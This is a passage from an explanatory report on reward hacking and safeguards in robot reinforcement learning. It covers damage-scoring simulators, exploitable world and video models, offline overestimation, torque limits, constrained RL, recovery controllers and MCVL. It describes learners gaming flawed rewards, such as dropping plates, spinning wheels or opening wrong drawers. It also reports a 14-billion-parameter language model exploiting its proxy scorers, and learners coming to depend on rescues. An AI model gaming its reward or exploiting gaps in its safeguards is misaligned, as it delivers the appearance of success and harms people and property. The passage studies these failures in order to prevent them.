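Pausing does not undo the physical effects that have already occurred. If the exploit causes damage at a rate of $h$ per hour and engineers notice after $T$ hours, the total damage is $hT$, however well they fix the reward. The delay can be long, because early in training an exploit looks like progress. A long delay also makes it hard to choose which saved policy to reload. A policy saved the day before may already contain a milder form of the exploit, and going back a month would discard a month of useful learning.

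Engineers need to restore more than the policy file, because many algorithms also store past experience and keep learning from it. The Open Ant's SAC algorithm can store a million steps, or 33 hours of robot time. If engineers reload the policy but keep this stored experience, which includes the exploit and its high rewards, the algorithm can relearn the exploit before the robot repeats it.

Training programs also adjust the difficulty of the task as the robot improves, but an ordinary saved policy does not record the current difficulty. Bora's humanoid had worked up to target speeds of 1.7 metres per second. When training resumed from a saved policy, the target fell back to 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 rounds, so the robot was in effect training for a different objective. Bora recommends saving the difficulty level together with the policy.

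Engineers may also need more examples of the exploit to rewrite the reward, which is a problem on hardware. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that runs the exploiting policy alongside a trusted one, then uses people's preferences between the two behaviours to lower the reward only where it was wrongly high. Repeating the exploit is harmless in a simulator, but here a real machine would have to carry it out again. Engineers would also have to put the machine back in the same situation after retraining to check that the repair had worked.

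A sensible team would therefore pause the robot and do as much of the repair as possible offline. Engineers can recalculate the reward for every recorded step and retrain on the stored data without moving the robot, but only if they recorded what the new reward measures. The Open Ant's software can log motor temperature, for example, but the standard set of 24 readings does not include it. A team that had recorded only the standard set would have to collect new data on the robot to penalise overheating.

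## What training in simulation or from logs can miss

Engineers can fix a flaw offline only if they know about it. In an ordinary simulator, a plate that falls onto a counter doesn't break, so a policy that drops plates can pass every test. A laboratory training on hardware would have noticed the problem when the first plate broke, but a company that trained in simulation might install the policy on a thousand robots before customers report the flaw.

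### Giving simulated objects a health score

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, call the safety of simulation "largely artificial" because most simulators do not measure the damage an action would cause in reality. Their tool, OopsieVerse, adds a measure of damage to two existing robot simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. It includes 32 household tasks, such as putting a cereal box on a shelf that also holds a wine glass. In most tasks, the robot can reach the goal either carefully or by a damaging shortcut.

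Every tracked object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100. Health falls when a part bears too much force and, in OmniGibson, also when it gets too hot, too cold or too wet. An object's health is that of its most damaged part.

For mechanical damage, OopsieVerse combines the contact forces on a part into a single load:

$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp$$

Here $F_\parallel$ is the force along the direction in which the part is accelerating, as in an impact, and $F_\perp$ is the remaining force, as when something squeezes the part. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the part is to each. The health lost in one step of the simulation is

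$$d = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is a threshold and $\Lambda$ the number of points lost for each unit of load above it.

For a plate, Balaji and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\mathcal{E} = 50$ and $\Lambda = 10$. Suppose a robot puts the plate down hard, with a force of 54 newtons along the direction of acceleration and 4 newtons across it. The load is $54 + 0.5 \times 4 = 56$, which is 6 above the threshold. The plate loses $10 \times 6 = 60$ of its 100 points, so a second landing like this would destroy it. With a load of 49, it would lose no points.

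### Completing a task and completing it safely

Balaji and colleagues used these scores to test GR00T, a vision-language-action model from the chip company NVIDIA, without training it further.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
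| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |

Someone who looked only at the middle column would think the robot was good at opening microwaves. The paper reports 30 trials per task, although every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number of trials out of 25. With either number, the gap for the microwave door is far too large to be chance. The gap shows how much damage an ordinary success rate can miss, but it is not evidence of reward hacking, because nobody had trained GR00T on a reward for these tasks.

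Another experiment did involve reward hacking. A simulated robot started with a plate in its gripper and had to place it on a counter. The reward rose as the plate came closer to its target, with a large bonus for success. A policy trained from scratch on this reward learned to drop the plate, because that reduced the distance quickly. Balaji and colleagues then subtracted $w$ times the lost health from the reward. They counted a completion as safe if the robot finished the task and every object's health stayed above 95. With $w = 2$, safe completion rose from almost 0 to over 80 percent, but Balaji and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated the training. They also used the penalty to improve two policies that had learned from human demonstrations. Safe completion rose from 20 to 100 percent when moving a cup of water, and from 13 to 33 percent when shelving the cereal box.

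When the simulator did not score damage, it rewarded a policy that would smash real crockery. But adding damage scores let engineers find and correct the flaw without breaking any real dishes.

Balaji and colleagues also ran policies on a real robot arm, which had to shelve the cereal box in one task and pour water near a laptop in the other. For each task, one policy had learned from demonstrations that people recorded without seeing the health scores. The other had learned from a larger set of demonstrations, after the researchers removed every one in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy had 10 trials, so each method had 20 across the two tasks.

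| Result on the real arm | Unfiltered demonstrations | Filtered demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 70% | 75% |
| Task completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a fragile object or spilling water on the laptop, fell from 15 trials to 3. With so few trials, the true reduction could plausibly be about 30 to 77 percentage points. The simulated scores therefore helped prevent real accidents. But the improvement came from choosing better examples to imitate, so it does not show that a policy trained with the damage penalty would be equally safe on hardware.

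### What the damage scores leave out

Balaji and colleagues describe their damage rule as an approximation, and users have to set its numbers by hand for each kind of object. The simulation misses damage if a threshold is too high and reports false damage if it is too low. The microwave has a threshold of 100 and loses one point of health per unit of load above it at every simulation step. A steady pull with a load of 110 therefore removes 10 points per step and uses up its health in ten steps, probably a fraction of a second. Many real microwaves would survive that, so the 4 percent figure may overstate the danger.

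The threshold also leaves out fatigue damage. A plate can land ten thousand times with a load of 49 and still have a health of 100, so an exploit that wears out a joint by repeating a gentle movement would earn a perfect safety score.

Only objects and the robot have health, so the scores do not measure injury to people. The penalty is also a proxy. If dropping a plate removes 60 points of health and gains $g$ units of task reward, and the penalty is $w$ per point lost, then dropping it increases total reward whenever $g > 60w$. If designers set $w$ too low, the policy would cause damage even though the simulator records it.

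### One flaw on many machines

If an exploit causes damage at a rate of $h$ per hour on each machine, and $N$ machines repeat it for $T$ hours before anyone notices, the total damage is $NhT$. One robot that learns on hardware and exploits its reward for 100 hours causes $100h$ of damage. A thousand robots with the same frozen policy cause $1{,}000h$ in one hour, which is ten times as much, even though their owners notice a hundred times sooner.

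A real-world trial before release might catch the exploit, but only if it measures failures such as opening the wrong drawer as well as successes. When Luo and colleagues moved their drawer-opening policies to a real arm, the flawed reward had almost tripled the rate of opening the wrong drawer, but it had also raised the success rate from 10.8 to 17.5 percent. Engineers who counted only successes would have seen progress both in simulation and on hardware. Training with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

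A company can copy a policy to many machines whether it was trained in simulation or by one robot on hardware, but the robot on hardware has already learned with real friction, crockery and doors. Frozen copies are easier to correct than robots that keep learning, because engineers can send the same corrected policy to every machine. If a thousand robots each keep learning, each could find a different exploit.

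### How a policy exploits an imperfect model of the world

In the examples so far, the simulated physics was roughly right but the reward left something out. A policy can also exploit errors in the physics when the reward is sound, as the simulated Ant did when it slid forward by jittering its feet.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general definition. A world model predicts what happens after each action. It may be a physics simulator or a neural network that has learned from recordings. Let $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy in the real world and $J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$ its expected total reward in the model, with the same reward function in both. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

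$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

Suppose a simulated gripper succeeds in 90 percent of attempts when it holds a cup by the rim and 80 percent when it holds it by the handle. On the real robot, the rim grip succeeds in 20 percent of attempts and the handle grip in 80 percent. Training in the simulator favours the rim grip, even though it is much worse on the real robot. The definition does not require such a large loss. The Open Ant's simulator also meets it, since the policy that was fastest in simulation was only the sixth fastest on the robot.

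The definition copies the one for hackable rewards, with two versions of the physics in place of two reward functions, and the main theorem is similar. If a learner can choose from a set of policies that includes every small variation on at least one of them, then any imperfect world model is exploitable, with two exceptions. One is when the policies rank in exactly the same order in the model and in reality. The other is when all the policies earn the same reward as each other in the model, or all do in reality. The result still holds if the learner can choose only nearly optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones.

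The proof starts with the same geometric argument as for reward functions. If reward rises fastest in different directions in the model and in reality, some small change to a policy raises reward in the model and lowers it in reality. If the directions agree throughout even a small region of policies, the model and reality must rank all policies alike. This second step is harder to prove than it is for reward functions, because total reward is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities that describe the physics.

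For a finite list of policies, designers can nearly always find an imperfect reward function that is safe to maximise. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small condition missing from the original proof and shows that world models have no matching guarantee.

Like the theorem on reward functions, this one assumes finite numbers of states and actions and counts any reversal, however small. The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the largest reversal in total reward that the designers will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ can occur if the learner's effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, is at most

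$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With a model error of 1 percent and a tolerance of 1, this gives

$$H = \frac{2 + \sqrt{0 + 400}}{2} = 11 \text{ steps}$$

For the Open Ant under SAC, 11 steps would be 1.3 seconds of walking, but its discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. To keep the same guarantee over 100 steps, the model could be wrong by only about 0.01 percent.

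This is a strict standard for physics simulators. If a simulator always puts a joint at 30.0 degrees and the real joint always stops at 30.1, and the model treats these as different states, then $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to two steps, even though the error may be harmless in practice. The formula shows how quickly the guarantee weakens with longer planning, but engineers cannot use it to judge whether their own simulator is good enough.

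### Video models that turn failures into successes

Some developers now replace hand-written simulators with neural networks that generate video predicting the results of a robot's actions. These networks learn mostly from recordings of successful work, and they tend to show success even where the robot would fail. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a network was instructed to show a humanoid robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton, but the video showed the robot lifting it cleanly.

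In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by releasing the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions in a simulator to see which ones failed. A published world model gave 79 percent of 484 confirmed failures a score above 0.5, which they counted as predicting success. The model was no better than chance at ranking successes above failures.

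A policy's score inside such a model is therefore inflated, particularly if the policy is poor. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted and true success rates in 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The line that best fitted the older models' predictions was

$$\text{predicted} = 0.919 \times \text{true} + 0.087$$

so a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9 percent of the time.

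Training a policy in a video model makes the model's errors matter more, because training reinforces actions that the model wrongly shows succeeding. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a grasp that succeeds in the generated video and fails on the real robot. The paper gives two reasons why errors grow. First, the model builds each new stretch of video on its own earlier output, so small mistakes accumulate. If each stretch had a 2 percent chance of a serious error, only 36 percent of 50-stretch runs would be free of one. Second, the policy changes during training and starts to choose actions that were rare in the recordings, where the model is least accurate.

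Jiang and colleagues start some of the generated runs close to the critical moment, so errors have less time to build up. They also collect new runs with the improved policy and retrain the world model on them. On a Franka robot arm, with 30 trials for each of three tasks, average success rose from 51.1 to 80.0 percent. An earlier method without these measures reached 64.5 percent.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead reduce the reward when the video looks unreliable:

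$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

Here $H$ is the estimated unreliability of the video, from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. On a real humanoid robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 out of 40 trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

Both groups' final policies worked better on real robots than the ones they started from. An exploitable model can still be useful for training, as long as engineers do not assume that success rates in the model will hold on real robots.

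A more direct remedy is to train the model on failures as well as successes. After Xu and colleagues retrained their models with confirmed failures included, the number of failures on a real arm for which the model predicted something closer to success fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. But a model can also reduce such errors by predicting failure everywhere. On one group of simulated tasks, the model scored only 2.5 percent of failures as successes, but 99 percent of successes as failures.

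The researchers had to run the altered actions on the real arm to find out which ones failed. Someone may have to damage real hardware before this kind of simulator can predict damage reliably.

### Actions that the logs do not contain

Learning from logs involves no simulated physics to exploit, but it has a similar weakness in its estimates of how good each action is. Many algorithms train the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

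$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum covers every action the machine could take next, including actions that don't appear in the recordings. The estimates for those actions are guesses based on other data, and the maximum picks out guesses that are too high.

Suppose eight possible actions are missing from the logs and each is worth 5. The estimates of their value are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the eight estimates will then average about 7.8. If the recorded actions are worth 6, the policy will prefer an unrecorded action that is really worth less. This overestimate also enters the training target for the previous step, so it spreads to earlier decisions.

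A robot learning on hardware would try the action, receive a reward of about 5 and correct its estimate. A learner with only logs gets that correction only when somebody runs the policy on a real machine. If the delivery robot's logs show it taking corners only at low speed, with higher speed always bringing higher reward and no crashes, the algorithm may rate full speed as best for corners.

To engineers, this would look similar to reward hacking, with excellent scores during training and bad behaviour afterwards. It is not reward hacking in the strict sense, because it could happen even with a perfect reward function.

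Conservative methods counter the overestimates in two ways, as *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) explains. Some keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Others lower the estimates for unfamiliar actions. The best-known method of the latter kind comes from *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In simplified form, it minimises

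$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - Q_{\text{target}})^2\big] + \kappa\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The first term fits the estimates to the recorded results. The second lowers the estimates for actions that the new policy favours and raises them for recorded actions, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly it does so. Fitting the data keeps the estimates for recorded actions close to their true values, but nothing offsets the reduction for unrecorded actions. In the example, the misleading estimate of 7.8 might fall to 4, and the policy would return to a recorded action worth 6.

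With a suitable $\kappa$, the policy's estimated value is provably no higher than its true value. However, Levine and colleagues note that the method tends to underestimate too much, so it may reject an unrecorded action that is actually better.

The guarantee also applies to the reward function that engineers wrote, not the objective they intended. If the delivery robot's logs include hours of wheel-spinning against a wall that earned 3,600 units an hour, the data support a high value for this exploit, and nothing in a conservative method would steer the robot away from it.

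### Can cautious offline training make later hacking worse?

Engineers could combine the two kinds of learning by training a cautious policy from logs and then letting it adapt on the machine. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that more caution in the offline stage led to more reward hacking in the online stage, though the learner was a language model with 14 billion parameters.

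Sahoo and colleagues first trained the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, one better and one worse, using direct preference optimisation. In this method, a number $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. They made three versions, with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each version on school mathematics problems, using the average score from three smaller models as the reward. The true measure was the share of correct answers. They divided the reward and the true measure by their starting values, and defined hacking damage as the total amount by which the scaled reward exceeded the scaled true measure.

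The damage rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The suggested explanation is that caution narrows the model's range of answers, and that the three scoring models disagree more within that range, which gives the learner errors to exploit.

The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports no repeated runs, and three results would fall in a given order by chance one time in six. Changing $\beta$ also changed the penalty during the online stage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline caution. For most of training, the reward was below the true measure on this scale, which is the opposite of hacking. In the least cautious version, the difference reached minus three million, probably because a starting value was close to zero.

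The proposed explanation also fits the measurements poorly. The variety of answers, measured as entropy, was almost the same in all three versions, and the most cautious version's answers became slightly more varied during online training. However, the scoring models disagreed more about the cautious versions' answers, as the explanation requires.

Even if the finding is correct, it would apply to a robot or a car only under certain conditions. The machine would have to keep learning after its offline training, which a frozen policy does not do. Its reward would have to contain errors that the cautious policy could easily reach from its normal behaviour. A learned reward such as Robometer could easily have such errors, while a direct measurement of distance, as on the Open Ant, is less likely to. The kind of caution also matters. Direct preference optimisation resembles methods that keep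 a robot close to recorded actions, but conservative Q-learning instead lowers value estimates and could behave quite differently once the robot starts to explore. Finally, the extra hacking would have to cause physical harm, unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

Researchers could use Luo and colleagues' drawer task to test directly whether more cautious policies open the wrong drawer more often. They could train policies from the same logs with several degrees of caution, repeat each run a few times, and let every policy adapt to Robometer's reward in simulation. The simulator's record of which drawer moved would then show how often each policy opened the wrong one.

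## Safeguards when learning must happen on hardware

Some conditions a robot must cope with are hard to simulate, and others, like the dust under the Open Ant, arise only once it is in use. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* reports raising every torque a policy commanded by 30 percent when moving it from a simulator to a real PR2, a two-armed research robot, because the real joints had much more friction. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots in shops and homes will also meet objects, layouts and rare failures that no fixed dataset covers.

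### How far training on real robots has spread

Wang and colleagues trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots at once. The robots practised eight tasks, from restocking grocery shelves to brewing tea, for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of data. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. Operators took over when they judged that a robot needed correcting, and the robots regularly received the updated policy. The average score reached 0.95. On the four longest tasks it was 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the same method trained only on recorded data.

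The company Physical Intelligence had already used reinforcement learning on real-world experience in _π*0.6_ (2025). Its method combines the robots' own attempts with human corrections. The robots folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failure rate.

Two reports from October 2026 describe robots that learn on hardware by imitation. In one, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots share one policy. People reset the scene after each attempt and mark it as a success or a failure. The policy then learns to imitate the robots' own successful actions, with extra weight on situations like those just before a failure. The success rate for packing phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. A local fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average,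 or about once per robot every 35 hours.

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, trained a two-armed robot in sessions of less than an hour, using only attempts that a person had confirmed as successful. They avoided reinforcement learning because it usually learns long sequences of movements from a single success or failure signal, which can make training unstable.

The four reports show that published work on robots learning on hardware has reached dozens of machines, with people still resetting scenes, judging results or taking over. Four reports cannot show what share of all robots learn this way.

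Imitating successful attempts is also closer to reinforcement learning than it sounds. Let $y$ be 1 for an attempt that people mark as successful and 0 for any other. The standard rule for increasing the success rate is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[y] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers. Failed attempts add nothing to the sum, and each successful one makes its own actions more likely, just as imitation would. If an operator marks a phone as correctly packed without noticing a cracked screen, both methods reinforce the movements that cracked it.

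### Limits on torque and speed

The simplest safeguard sits between the policy and the motors. If the policy commands a torque $T$ and the limit is $T_{\text{lim}}$, the robot applies

$$T' = \max(\min(T,\, T_{\text{lim}}),\, -T_{\text{lim}})$$

A limit on force applies from the start of training, whatever the reward function, and works even against exploits that nobody foresaw. It cannot prevent harm that needs little force, such as nudging a loaded shelf until it falls, or wear that builds up over thousands of repetitions.

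A limit also usually leaves the exploit earning more reward than the intended behaviour. The delivery robot earns one unit of reward for each metre its wheels turn. Suppose engineers cap the wheel speed at 0.5 metres per second. The robot can press against a wall, spin its wheels at that speed and earn 1,800 units an hour. When it drives down the corridor, it has to slow down for doors and people, so it averages at most 0.4 metres per second and earns at most 1,440 units an hour. The same holds for any speed cap, because the robot can spin its wheels at the cap against a wall but averages less than that in the corridor.

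The cap does reduce the damage. The robot hits the wall with a quarter of the energy it would have at one metre per second, and its tyres slide half as far each hour as they would at that speed.

A torque limit might happen to prevent this exploit. The tyres slip when they push with about 118 newtons, so if the limit kept the push below that, the wheels would stall and the counter would stop. But if an exploit needs no more force or speed than ordinary work, no limit on force or speed can prevent it and still let the robot do its job.

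### A cap on expected harm

*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* adjusts the torque limit according to how safely the robot has behaved. Let $p_u$ be the share of time steps on which the robot breaks a safety rule, such as tilting a full cup too far. If damage happens only when the robot breaks the rule, and the worst possible damage is proportional to the torque limit, then in suitable units

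$$\mathbb{E}[d] \le p_u\, T_{\text{lim}} \le D_{\text{safe}}$$

keeps the expected damage $d$ below the tolerated amount $D_{\text{safe}}$. The method works as follows:

1. The robot starts with a policy trained in simulation and a low torque limit.
2. It makes several attempts, and the algorithm updates the policy.
3. The algorithm measures $p_u$ and adds an estimate of how much it could rise once the policy and the limit change.
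4. It divides $D_{\text{safe}}$ by this higher figure to get the next torque limit.

With $D_{\text{safe}}$ at 0.5, a predicted $p_u$ of 50 percent gives a limit of 1 newton metre, and 20 percent gives 2.5.

The researchers had the PR2 swirl a cup full of almonds. Over about eight minutes, it spilled an average of 7.8 almonds with this method and 18.2 without torque limits. The method should start with a torque limit so low that expected damage stays acceptable even if the robot breaks the rule on every step. The real joints had too much friction for that, so the researchers started at 1.8 newton metres, with $D_{\text{safe}}$ at 1.3. At that limit, expected damage was guaranteed to be acceptable only if the robot broke the rule on less than 72 percent of steps. The estimated damage stayed below the cap in all three training runs.

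Constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to any cost that designers can count:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le D$$

Here $c_t$ might be 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. One common method trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and adjusts the price $\lambda$ after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - D)\right)$$

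where $C$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ the step size. If the robot falls too often, the price of falling rises. This can counteract a reward function that leaves out falls, without anyone having to guess the right penalty in advance. It does nothing about harm that $c_t$ leaves out, and the price rises only after the robot has fallen.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested two constrained algorithms on simulated robots, with a cap of 0.05 falls per episode. Both met the cap on HalfCheetah, where staying upright is easy, but exceeded it on the Ant and on a model of the Go1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. On the Go1, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) settled at 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times the cap. A robot that met the cap exactly would still fall about 50 times in 1,000 episodes.

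### Recovery controllers

Engineers can also let a second controller take over before the robot fails. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2016), in *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator*, tried this in a car-racing game that they could not speed up or look inside. An instructor sometimes drove safely and sometimes deliberately strayed to the edge of the road, and a neural network learned to tell the two apart. Whenever the network classified the car as in danger, a policy trained to imitate a human driver took over the steering. In the last and longest part of training, this reduced accidents from 44.5 to 23.3 per 25 minutes of driving. Takeovers became rarer as the learner improved.

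Takeovers can also make a learning algorithm credit the wrong actions. Suppose a walking robot leans too far forward, and the recovery controller makes it step back and steadies it. The robot walks on and earns reward. An algorithm that attributes the whole run to the policy credits it with the recovery controller's step. Some methods record the action the policy proposed instead of the one the recovery controller took. If the policy proposed leaning even further, the algorithm then links that action to a good result.

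SafeExplorer corrects this by learning only from the policy's own choices. It defines a safe region around the robot's normal standing height and posture, and the recovery controller acts whenever the robot leaves that region. The policy changes according to

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \sum_t m_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the robot is inside the safe region at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the total reward of the run, and $J_{\text{mix}}$ is the expected value of $G$ when the policy and the recovery controller share control. The sum therefore includes only steps on which the policy chose the action, but $G$ also counts reward from after a rescue.

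The rule follows because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices, the recovery controller's choices and the physical results. Only the policy's choices depend on $\theta$, so the other terms disappear from the derivative. The usual alternative is to reweight each action by how likely the policy was to choose it compared with the recovery controller. This is impossible if the controller always gives the same response to the same situation, because there is then no probability density to divide by.

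Daneshmand and colleagues add three features. The learner receives no task reward while the recovery controller acts, so needing a rescue reduces the reward it can earn. The policy also imitates the recovery controller's actions, but only from rescues that succeeded. The safe region starts small and grows during training.

The table gives the average number of falls in training over ten runs of each method on each simulated robot. The baseline is standard PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

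| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO with an adjustable price on falls | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including falls while training the recovery controller | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21 compared with PPO, and earned a similar or higher reward. But training the recovery controllers also caused many falls. If the total for a single training run includes those falls, the factors drop to 21, 2.0 and 2.8. A laboratory could reuse one recovery controller for many runs, or train it in simulation or in a protective rig.

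All of these tests ran in simulation, and Daneshmand and colleagues do not claim that the method is practical on hardware. Training the Go1 took the equivalent of 44 hours of robot time, and even with SafeExplorer the robot fell about once every three minutes.

The method also depends on a good recovery controller. On the Ant, about 9 percent of rescues ended in a fall. SafeExplorer reached the target reward in all ten runs, while versions that did not restrict imitation to successful rescues reached it in at most two of ten. In a separate test with a simulated two-legged walker, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a recovery controller can save a robot that is about to fall before using that controller in training.

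### Human intervention

A human operator can stand in for a recovery controller when nobody knows how to program one, and can recognise dangers that no safety rule describes. But like a safety driver, the operator has to notice the problem in time. The theoretical learners that ask for help avoid this difficulty because they choose when to ask, whereas these robots rely on the operator to decide when to step in.

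Human takeovers, like a recovery controller, mix actions from two sources. When Wang and colleagues trained on logs for the longer tasks, they estimated an action's value from the next ten blocks of movement. This worked less well on the real robots, possibly because those ten blocks often included both the policy's actions and an operator's. They therefore looked only one block ahead.

Gu and colleagues instead label each stretch of 50 actions by whether a human or the policy chose them, and discard stretches that contain both. When the robot works alone, they set the policy to produce actions like those labeled human. People controlled the robot for a smaller share of the time as training went on.

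Close supervision is hard to extend to a large fleet. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people no longer correct the robots' movements during this stage of training. They now mark results and reset scenes, which requires fewer skilled operators, but marking an attempt after it ends cannot prevent damage during it.

### Starting from a trained policy

A robot that starts with a policy trained in simulation or by imitation avoids the random actions of early learning. In Hilleli and El-Yaniv's racing-game experiment, training the system to imitate a human driver beforehand reduced accidents at the start of reinforcement learning from 116.6 to 67 per 25 minutes.

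Training in simulation first does not repair a flawed reward. If engineers use the same reward function in simulation and on hardware, the robot may already have learned the exploit before it first moves, as the arm that opened the wrong drawers had. But engineers can look for the exploit in simulation, before anything breaks. The robot may also unlearn an exploit that works only in simulation, but it has to try it on hardware first.

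### Rejecting suspicious experience

Limits and takeovers restrict what a robot does. The method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, or MCVL, restricts what it learns from. It treats each new experience as a possible change to the learner's values and predicts the effect of that change before accepting it:

1. A learned reward model predicts the reward for each action. If the actual reward is close to the prediction, the algorithm stores the experience as usual.
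2. If the two differ, the algorithm makes two copies of the learner. It trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It runs the two resulting policies in a model of the environment and scores each with the learner's current estimates:

$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat{R}(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n, a_n)$$

4. If the policy trained with the new experience scores lower, the algorithm discards that experience and resets the environment.

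Here $\hat{R}$ is the reward model and $Q$ is the estimate of later reward. Both stay fixed during the comparison, so the new experience cannot change how it is evaluated. Looking only one update ahead did not work reliably, because by the time the policy visibly changed, the learner's estimates already favoured the exploit.

The researchers tested the method on their simulated Ant with the faulty sensor, which adds ten times the force of a hard contact to the reward. A landing with a force of 450, in the simulator's units, would earn a bonus of 4,500 if the Ant was moving fast enough. The reward model had learned from random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the fault, so it would not predict such a bonus. When the algorithm then compared the two copies, the one trained on the hard landing would score lower under the old estimates, because it would make more hard landings at the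 expense of walking.

Over ten runs, MCVL walked about as well as a learner that received the correct reward. Training took about three times as long as with the ordinary algorithm.

If the method's estimates of a policy's true return are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, it is also guaranteed to reject any experience that would lower the true return by more than $2\varepsilon$. But small errors add up over a run. With the settings of the paper's grid-world tests, an error of 0.1 in each predicted reward can by itself make $\varepsilon$ about 1.6. The guarantee then covers only losses greater than about 3.1, although the reward for a single step lies between −1 and 1.

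On a real robot, MCVL could prevent thousands of repeated hard landings but not the first, because the algorithm rejects a landing only after it has happened. It also does not restrict exploration. Each rejection would require someone to reset the robot or stop it from learning until the next episode. The Ant test used the simulator to compare the two policies. A physical robot would need a model of its surroundings, and the researchers tested a learned model only in a simple grid world.

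MCVL would not stop the delivery robot from spinning its wheels. The reward model would learn from ordinary driving that turning wheels earn reward. It would then correctly predict the reward for spinning against the wall, so the algorithm would accept the experience without a check. The researchers acknowledge the same weakness for the CoastRunners boat race. Their method suits a reward signal that suddenly departs from its earlier pattern, as when a sensor fails, rather than one that was wrong from the start.

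### Relying on a safeguard or exploiting its gaps

A learner can come to depend on being rescued if rescues reduce its reward only slightly. Suppose a robot earns 10 points a second with a fast gait but needs one rescue a minute, during which it earns nothing for five seconds, so it earns 550 points a minute. With a careful gait that earns 8 points a second and never needs rescuing, it earns only 480, so training favours the fast gait. If 3 percent of rescues fail, the robot using the fast gait falls about once every 33 minutes. Subtracting more than 70 points per rescue would make the careful gait score higher.

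Results from the simulated Go1 suggest that the size of the penalty for using the recovery controller affects how often the robot falls, but a larger penalty didn't always reduce falls. One of the methods that Daneshmand and colleagues compared with SafeExplorer subtracts a penalty for every step under the recovery controller. It averaged 3,651 falls with a penalty of 0.3 points, 4,573 with 1 point and 2,314 with 3 points.

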